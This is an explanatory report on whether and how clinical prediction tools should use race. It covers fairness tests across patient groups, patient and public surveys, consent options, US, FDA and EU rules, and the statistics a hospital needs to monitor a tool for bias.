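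Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, propose replacing race as a stand-in for biology with social and environmental factors, including structural racism. They call this approach "race-aware", but that term usually describes the kind of tool they criticise, which takes race as an input. Two people who both say they support race-aware medicine may therefore disagree about whether tools should use race as an input.

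### The no-group-worse-off test

In *Fairness without Harm*, Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) proposed a test of whether groups gain from an adapted tool, based on two principles of medical ethics: do the best one can for patients, and do no harm. They argued that equal error rates are a poor goal for medicine because developers can reach them by making a tool perform worse for the group it serves better. In one of their examples, a single tool with equal error rates is wrong half the time for both groups, while a separate tool for each group would be wrong only a third of the time.

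Let h₀ be the common tool, which ignores race, and let h_g be the version for group g. R_g(h) is the error rate of tool h among members of group g. The adapted tool passes if, for every group g and every other group g′,

R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀)

R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_g′)

Ustun and colleagues name two conditions. Rationality means that no group does worse with its own version than it would with the common tool. Envy-freeness means that no group would do better with another group's version.

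In an invented example, a common tool recommends scans for some of 1,000 patients. A developer then builds an adapted tool that adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each racial group.

| | Patients | Wrong with the common tool | Wrong with the adapted tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 700 | 140 (20%) | 126 (18%) |
| Black | 200 | 60 (30%) | 40 (20%) |
| Asian | 100 | 20 (20%) | 26 (26%) |
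| Everyone | 1,000 | 220 (22%) | 192 (19.2%) |

The new tool has a lower average error, but Asian patients now get six more wrong recommendations than before. A developer who looked only at the bottom row would miss this and adopt the tool. Asian patients can do worse because the adapted tool still gives age, body weight and every other input the same importance for everyone, and the largest group has the most influence on that importance. If body weight matters more for Asian patients, a fixed number of points can't capture that.

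To check for envy, the developer runs each group's patients through every version.

| Error rate for | White version | Black version | Asian version |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 18% | 24% | 23% |
| Black patients | 33% | 20% | 28% |
| Asian patients | 19% | 29% | 26% |

Asian patients do best with the version built for White patients. If the developer gives it to them, total errors fall again, to 126 + 40 + 19 = 185, or 18.5%. Every group then does better than with the common tool, and none would gain by switching to another version.

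Real models fail in this way too. Suriyakumar and colleagues built a model that screened 1,152 people for sleep apnoea. Adding age and sex cut its overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised the rate for men under 30 from 23.9% to 26.7% and for women over 60 from 19.3% to 21.9%. They also tested the usual kind of clinical model on six datasets, with groups based on age, sex or HIV status. In four of the six, the model failed the test on error rates for at least one group, at a lenient significance level of 10%.

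They also tested race in a model that predicted which of 2,066 critically ill patients with kidney injury would die in intensive care. Adding race and sex cut the overall error by 1.4 percentage points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and by 1.9 points for men who were neither Black nor White. Predictions would have been more accurate for men in this last group if they had reported any other race.

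The test is easy to pass. The kidney-injury model passed it for Black women because adding race and sex cut its error rate for them by 3.5 points. But that rate was still 55.5%, worse than a coin toss. A tool therefore also needs a minimum level of accuracy for every group, as Mittelstadt and colleagues propose.

A separate model for each group sometimes helps, but developers have to check each time. In the kidney-injury data, it cut the error for Black men by about 16 points, though a model for such a small group could easily be unreliable. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) found that separate models worked well when the groups were balanced, but did no better than one common model on skin-lesion images divided by age or sex.

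With few patients, the decision to adapt a tool can depend on who has to prove benefit or harm. Suppose a group has 100 patients, and the common and adapted tools disagree about 10 of them. The common tool is right about seven and the adapted tool about three. If the tools were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the common tool would occur 17% of the time, so the developer can't show that adaptation made the tool more or less accurate for the group. With 1,000 patients and a split of 70 to 30, the loss of accuracy would be clear.

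The statistical test that Suriyakumar and colleagues describe assumes that a group benefits until the data show otherwise, so a race term that harms a small group could easily stay in the model. For race in particular, however, they want developers to include it only when there is evidence of benefit. That rule would remove the term in the example with 100 patients. It is safer where a race term has drawbacks of its own, but small groups will often miss out on an adaptation that would have helped them.

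The result also depends on how the developer defines the groups. Suppose that 160 of the 200 Black patients in the scan example were born in the United States and 40 in Africa. The adapted tool could cut errors from 48 to 24 among the American-born patients while raising them from 12 to 16 among the African-born patients. It would still pass the test for Black patients as a whole, because their errors would fall from 60 to 40. Ustun and colleagues want the test to cover the smallest groups identifiable in the data, but those groups have the fewest patients to test on.

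Patients do not always want the most accurate estimate. A patient hoping for a transplant may prefer one that makes their kidneys look worse. An error rate also counts a missed cancer the same as a needless scan, so a hospital should weight errors by their consequences. And adding race to a tool could improve its predictions of a biased label, such as spending, but still send help to the wrong patients.

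### What patients and the public want

Most people in two recent surveys accepted race as an input. *Multinational Public Opinion on Race, Ethnicity, and Algorithmic Reform in Medicine* covers an online survey of 994 adults in 43 countries that Adibi and colleagues ran in January 2026. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that 75.3% were comfortable with race or ethnicity as a predictor in a clinical calculator, compared with 47.1% for a postcode. For lung, kidney and heart calculators, 40% to 48% preferred the race-specific version and 17% to 28% preferred the race-free one.

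Many people were less happy with the categories. Depending on the calculator, between 22% and 43% disagreed that its racial categories represented them well. People can accept race as an input but find that none of the available categories fits them.

*Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms* (Diao, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reports a September 2024 survey of 1,750 US adults. When asked what information a doctor should use, 79.8% chose all available information, including race, and 20.1% wanted race left out. About 29% of Black and 30% of Hispanic respondents wanted it left out, compared with 17% of both White and Asian respondents. For a hypothetical cancer calculator, 8.8% were uncomfortable with the use of race, 22.3% with zip code and 39.3% with income. Replacing race with measures of poverty may therefore be scientifically better but still reduce patients' trust.

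Survey answers depend on how the question is worded, and it is hard to object to a doctor using "all available information." When Diao and colleagues asked people whether a doctor should never use their race, only 49.7% disagreed, 22.0% agreed, and more than a quarter took neither side. The 43-country sample was young (median age 32) and made up of volunteers from an online panel. The US survey left out people who don't use the internet or understand English well.

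Better survey samples wouldn't settle the ethical question. A White majority can't accept a risk on behalf of Black patients. In this survey, about seven in ten Black respondents also preferred to include race, so reformers can't claim that Black patients in general want it removed. But some people may accept a race term because they falsely believe it measures their genes, a belief that worries critics. Diao and colleagues say that preferences can't justify including or excluding race without evidence on accuracy, equity and outcomes.

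Specialists may see the matter differently from patients. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite a survey of 66 American lung doctors in which 64% recommended the race-averaged lung equations and 9% the race-specific ones. These doctors probably know more than most patients about the equations' history and weaknesses, but they are no better than patients at judging whether a patient finds a racial score offensive.

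The surveys are most useful on how doctors use race. In the US survey, 31.3% of people were uncomfortable if a doctor used their race without asking, but only 8.3% if the doctor discussed how and why. Yet only 8.6% said that anyone had ever told them their race had played a part in a medical decision.

### Consent and the choice to decline

Including race in a model can make predictions more accurate for a group on average but less accurate for some of its members, and some people would rather not give their race even if it would improve their predictions. In *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) designed models that let each patient choose whether to give personal information. Giving the information must make predictions more accurate, on average, for people like the patient. People who decline must get predictions at least as accurate, on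 average, as those of a single model built for everyone without the information. Patients see the expected gain before deciding, and are never asked for information that wouldn't improve their predictions.

Joren and colleagues give an invented example in which a model that doesn't use age or sex makes 50 errors among 101 patients. Adding everyone's age and sex cuts this to 24, but all 24 errors affect older women, for whom the first model made none. If people can decline to give this information, the older women keep the first model and the errors fall to zero. Real patients won't choose so perfectly. Joren and colleagues assume that people weigh the benefit of better predictions against the burden of giving the information, and that this burden differs from person to person.

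Patients who decline to give their race should get a common tool that the developer built and tested without race. If the race box is simply left blank, a tool may guess the missing answer or use a default. The Pooled Cohort Equations, for example, might give a Black patient who declined the estimate for White patients.

The common tool also has to be good enough to be a reasonable choice. In the scan example, it is wrong for 30% of Black patients, compared with 20% for the version that uses race. A Black patient who chose the common tool because they object to racial scores would get worse care. Developers should therefore keep improving the common tool, for example by measuring the factors that race stands in for.

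Patients can't decline something they don't know about. Anderson and colleagues describe a simple remedy in the 2020 version of UTICalc, a calculator for urinary infections in young children. It still used race, but alerted the user when race alone had pushed a child over the threshold for collecting urine. The doctor could then discuss this with the parents before using a catheter. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, 43% of Black adults, 40% of Hispanic adults and 60% of White adults thought they had little or no say in whether their doctor used AI in their care.

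Consent works best for diagnosis and for treatments that aren't scarce. A patient who wants a kidney would choose whichever version gave the most favourable estimate, so a transplant system needs one rule for everyone. An unconscious patient can't choose. An image model may infer race from an X-ray whatever the patient has said, so a hospital that promises to ignore race has to test whether its model uses it.

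Consent also can't make up for a bad prediction, so a hospital has to check the accuracy of both versions before it offers anyone a choice.

### Tailored presentation

The no-group-worse-off test also applies to language, pictures and tone, with kept appointments or completed referrals measured instead of error rates. A tailored reminder passes if each group gets at least as much care with its own version as with the plain one, and no group would do better with another group's version. Suppose a clinic's Spanish reminder includes a link for booking evening appointments and its English one doesn't. English speakers who work during the day would benefit from the link, so the clinic should add it to the English reminder.

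Clinics rarely have a good reason to restrict a style of presentation to one group. Anyone could choose any language, voice or set of pictures, and people can judge a voice in a way they can't judge a risk estimate. Letting people choose therefore removes much of the need to test whether a style suits them. The clinic still has to measure what happens afterwards, because people may enjoy a version that doesn't help them get care.

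Choice also limits stereotyping, which may not show up in a group average. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 Black women would book a mammogram after a plain message. A tailored message persuades 60 more to book but puts off 40 of the original 300, so bookings rise to 320 and the group passes the test. If every woman could pick the version that suited her, as many as 360 might book. The number of bookings also doesn't reflect the insult to women who book anyway, such as those who disliked the breast-screening chatbot's "Dr. Ebony".

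Guessing a patient's race to choose a version of a tool is worse than asking, even if the guess is usually right. Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients are Black, and software guesses correctly from names and addresses for 90% of Black patients and 90% of everyone else. It sends the version for Black patients to 90 Black patients and 90 other people, so half of those who get it are not Black. The clinic would do better to ask about what it needs to know, such as a patient's language, diet or plans to fast. The kidney patients in Leicester asked for such questions, which don't require a racial category.

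Patients should be able to easily decline a version tailored to their racial group and get a plain one with the same information, booking link and access to a person. The plain version should be the default, because otherwise patients would see any racial stereotype in the tailored version before they could decline it.

With a language model, the developer also has to run a counterfactual audit to check that changing the tone does not change the medical advice. If the tailored version gives different advice, it has become a race-aware tool and must pass the test of accuracy as well.

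## What do the rules require, and who checks?

As of December 2026, US law forbids hospitals that take federal money from discriminating through the tools they use in patient care, but leaves it to the hospitals to find out whether they are doing so. A separate rule, which ends on 28 December, requires developers of health record software to disclose how their predictive tools work. The European Union's AI Act lets developers use data on race to look for bias, but its requirements do not yet apply to AI medical devices. Most of the checking therefore falls to hospitals, and many don't do it.

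### The American ban on discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US health department, HHS, extended the ban to decision support. Section 92.210 of its rule, which appears in the Federal Register (2024), puts three duties on a hospital, clinic or insurer:

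1. It must not discriminate through its use of patient care decision support tools.
2. It must make reasonable, continuing efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race or another protected characteristic.
3. It must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

The second and third duties took effect on 1 May 2025. The rule also covers tools without any automation. *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives triage flowcharts as an example.

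The second duty depends on a tool's inputs. A hospital that still used the old kidney equation would have to identify it because the equation uses race. It would also have to identify the care-management algorithm that predicted spending, but only because that algorithm used age and sex. An X-ray model that takes only the image has no input that measures race, so the hospital has no specific duty to examine it, even though such models can infer race. The hospital could still break the general ban if the model missed more disease in Black patients.

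The rule sets no test and no acceptable gap between groups. HHS said it would consider a hospital's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had disclosed about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools. This flexibility helps small clinics but makes it hard to know when they, or anyone else, have done enough.

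The duties concerning race have survived so far. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the rule that covered gender identity, and HHS's *Notice of Vacatur* (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force. Enforcement is less certain. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* warned that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and gone through a major reorganisation. In April 2025 a presidential order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about policies that harm one group without intent to discriminate. Most of the bias researchers have found in health AI is unintentional in this way.

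### Disclosure by record-software developers

HHS's health technology office, ONC, certifies electronic record software. More than 96% of American hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified products, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to show users 31 facts about the tool, in a list often called a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including the tool's intended use, its training data, and whether it uses demographic data or social determinants of health. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label. Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools.

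In December 2025, ONC proposed in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* to remove 34 of the 60 criteria that software must meet for certification. The final rule, known as HTI-5, removes 14 and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It abolishes model cards and the risk-management duty, as proposed. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

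Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary, describes ONC's reasons for the change. ONC said that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards, and some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software.

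The objection is strong because the nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals to identify which tools use race, and the cards supplied that information. After 28 December, a hospital can get it only if the developer volunteers it or a contract requires the developer to provide it.

### The FDA and skin tone

The FDA reviews medical devices before companies can sell them, but many decision-support tools inside health records fall outside that review. The agency's most specific work on race has been on pulse oximeters, which tend to read too high on darker skin.

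Guidance from 2013 suggested testing an oximeter on at least ten healthy people, of whom at least two, or 15% if that was more, should have dark skin. Two people are too few to reveal the error. Suppose a device reads 1.5 points too high on dark skin on average, and that its average error varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The margin of error for a test on n people is

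1.96 × 1.5 / √n

which is 2.1 points for two people. The manufacturer could not distinguish this device from one with no error. With 38 people the margin falls to about half a point, and the error would be obvious.

In January 2025 the FDA proposed that companies test pulse oximeters sold for medical purposes on at least 150 people, with at least a quarter in each of three bands of a ten-shade skin tone scale. The darkest band could therefore include as few as 38 people. The proposal doesn't address devices already in use, and many of the cheap fingertip oximeters in shops are sold for general wellness and don't go through FDA review. FDA guidance isn't binding, although a company that doesn't follow it has to justify another method.

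The FDA is still gathering opinions on how to regulate generative AI. In 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper about a proposed approach to judging devices by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Under this approach, a chatbot that explains a test result would face lighter scrutiny than one that orders treatment.

### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

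Europe's data protection law bans most uses of data on racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. This makes it hard to audit a tool by race. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds an exception for developers of high-risk systems. These include software that prioritises emergency patients and AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. The developer may use sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under six conditions:

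- Other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The developer limits reuse of the data and protects people's identities, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents it.
- No other organisation receives or sees the data.
- The developer deletes the data after correcting the bias, or when the permitted storage period ends if that comes first.
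- The developer's records explain why the sensitive data were necessary.

These conditions protect patients but limit audits. The fourth prevents developers from pooling sensitive data, which could be the only way to get enough patients from a small ethnic group. The fifth may require developers to collect the data again when they release a new version of the tool. The exception applies only to developers, so a hospital that wants to audit a tool it has bought needs another legal basis. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to organisations that use AI and to systems that aren't high-risk.

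The Act's rules were originally due to start in August 2026 for emergency triage software and August 2027 for AI medical devices. The Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

### Before a hospital buys a tool

With model cards ending, Nonalgorithmic advises American hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and require them again with every update. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) gives hospital leaders a pre-purchase checklist, sample contract clauses, and criteria for deciding whether a model should keep race as an input.

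The most useful question is what the tool was trained to predict, because accuracy figures alone would not have exposed the bias in the spending algorithm.

The hospital also needs results for each racial group at the decision threshold it plans to use. For a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, these would include the number of patients with sepsis in each group, the share the tool caught, and the number of false alarms. A claim that the tool is "90% accurate for Black patients" means little if only 20 of them had sepsis, or if 90% of them never develop it, because a tool that never gave a warning would then be just as accurate.

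Good results at one hospital may not hold at another, as happened with chest X-ray models corrected for fairness in Boston. A hospital can test a tool on its own patients by recording the scores without showing them to staff. This is best done before launch, because alerts can change treatment and therefore the outcome. If a nurse responds to a correct warning by giving antibiotics early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the warning will look like a false alarm in the record.

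For language models, the hospital should test the whole system with the settings it will use. In the study of model teams, deleting race before the final step did not remove the racial gap in triage.

### Why a small hospital can miss a gap

Suppose a hospital admits 600 Black patients and 3,400 White patients a year, and 5% of each group develop sepsis. That gives 30 cases among Black patients and 170 among White patients. The warning tool catches 70% of the cases in Black patients and 80% of those in White patients.

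Over a year the tool will miss about nine Black patients with sepsis, compared with six if it worked as well for them as for White patients. To detect this gap, the hospital would have to notice three extra missed cases. But even a tool that caught 80% of cases in Black patients would miss nine or more in 13% of years by chance.

The uncertainty in the measured gap is roughly

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 30 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 170)

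or about nine percentage points. A gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is about twice that, so the tool would have to look 17 or 18 points worse for Black patients before the hospital could rule out chance. The table shows how likely a test is to detect a true gap.

| Data | Black patients with sepsis | White patients with sepsis | Chance of detecting 80% against 70% | Chance of detecting 80% against 60% |
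|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, one year | 30 | 170 | 20% | 56% |
| One hospital, five years | 150 | 850 | 71% | Over 99% |
| Ten such hospitals, one year | 300 | 1,700 | 94% | Over 99% |

A small hospital that finds no significant gap after a year has therefore learned very little. Waiting five years is unlikely to help much, since the developer will probably have changed the tool by then. Pooling data from ten hospitals works much better if they use the same version and threshold, but the tool can fail at one hospital without the failure showing in the combined results.

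The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that doctors eventually diagnose every case. Evaluating a tool would be harder still for Asian or Native American patients if the hospital had only three or four cases a year in each group. Runquist suggests a tiered approach for small hospitals and for those that mainly serve poor or uninsured patients, which have fewer resources to evaluate tools.

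### Monitoring a tool and stopping it

Small hospitals can still act on limited data if they set a minimum standard in advance instead of waiting for a statistically significant difference. In the sepsis example, the hospital could decide to pause the tool and investigate if it catches fewer than 70% of Black patients' cases in a year, which means missing at least ten of the 30.

| True share of cases caught | Chance that the rule triggers in a year |
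|---|---|
| 80% | 6% |
| 70% | 41% |
| 60% | 82% |

This rule is about twice as likely as the significance test to detect the ten-point gap, but it occasionally raises a false alarm. The hospital should apply the rule to every group and give one named person the authority to stop a failing tool immediately, because a committee that meets four times a year could leave the tool running for months.

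The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, monitor how the systems work, and suspend any system they believe poses a serious risk. No American federal rule sets out equivalent duties for the predictive tools in health records.

Stopping a tool can also do harm. The sepsis tool still catches 70% of cases in Black patients, and staff might otherwise miss some of these. If the person in charge stops the tool, they need a fallback, such as extra nurse checks. It may be better to keep it running with a lower threshold while the developer looks for the cause.

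Hospitals should also record what staff do with a tool's advice. Nonalgorithmic describes a pilot in six states where AI helps decide whether Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, will approve a treatment in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and 84% were approved after human review. Reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not, which a record of final decisions alone would not show.

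A hospital could break down its record of overrides by race. If doctors override a tool's low scores far more often for Black patients than for others, the tool may be underestimating Black patients' risk. The gap could also come from doctors treating the groups differently, so someone has to read a sample of the cases.

### How often anyone checks

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports an analysis of a 2023 national survey. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. These figures are self-reported, and the survey did not show how good the tests were. Hospitals with healthier finances were more likely to test their models. Most hospitals that used models got them from the developer of their record software,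 and these developers will soon no longer have to provide model cards.

Researchers often don't check for equity either. In a review that Okwei cites, only 5 of 84 studies of surgical decision support looked at it. The review covered published studies, so it doesn't show how often hospitals check the tools they use.

A hospital that finds bias has little evidence about how to fix it. *Mitigating Racial And Ethnic Bias And Advancing Health Equity In Clinical Algorithms* (Cary, Zink and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 109 articles from 2011 to 2022 and found no agreement on a single best method. Of 45 articles on particular tools, only one described a correction applied in clinical practice, and none followed patients forward in time to see whether a correction worked. Only seven articles compared methods for reducing racial bias.

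Nearly every article reported some success, sometimes with a loss of accuracy. The methods probably work less well than this suggests, since researchers are less likely to publish failures. Cary and colleagues also found few or no examples for generative AI, and their search ended before ChatGPT came out. There may be no single best method, because a biased label, a shortage of cases and a badly placed threshold need different remedies. Hospitals need to know which remedy works for which problem, but few of the articles address that question.

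### Cost and delay

Critics of regulation argue that rules raise the price of useful tools and keep them from patients. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ONC expects the rule to save $1.55 billion over time, equivalent to $108.1 million a year. The national coordinator, Tom Keane, said certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling." The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-software companies, expects several of the changes to help developers and the clinicians who use their products.

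The estimated savings of $108 million a year cover the whole rule, not just model cards, and some costs may move to hospitals. The estimate works out to about $18,000 a year for each of the roughly 6,000 American hospitals. If each hospital spends more than that on lawyers' and analysts' time to get the same information through contracts, the change loses money overall. One disclosure by the developer can serve hundreds of hospitals that would otherwise negotiate separately, and small hospitals have the least bargaining power.

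The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to good tools, discourage investment and hand leadership in medical AI to other countries. The Chamber supports judging devices by their independence and the consequences of their errors, but opposes the FDA treating software as a device when it falls outside the legal definition.

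Delaying a tool does the most harm where patients have few alternatives. Okwei describes a smartphone system in Dominica that checked 587 people for eye damage from diabetes. It caught 77.5% of those who needed a referral and correctly cleared 91.5% of the others. If regulators had first insisted on hundreds of cases from every ethnic group, people without access to a specialist could have lost their sight. A delay would be easier to justify for a tool that replaces a good human service.

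A hospital can reduce the delay by using a promising tool in one department, keeping the existing checks, and collecting results by race until it has enough cases to decide whether to expand. Some patients benefit sooner, but this works only if the hospital knows what the tool predicts, learns of every update and can stop using it without paying a penalty. After 28 December, American hospitals will have to negotiate those terms themselves.
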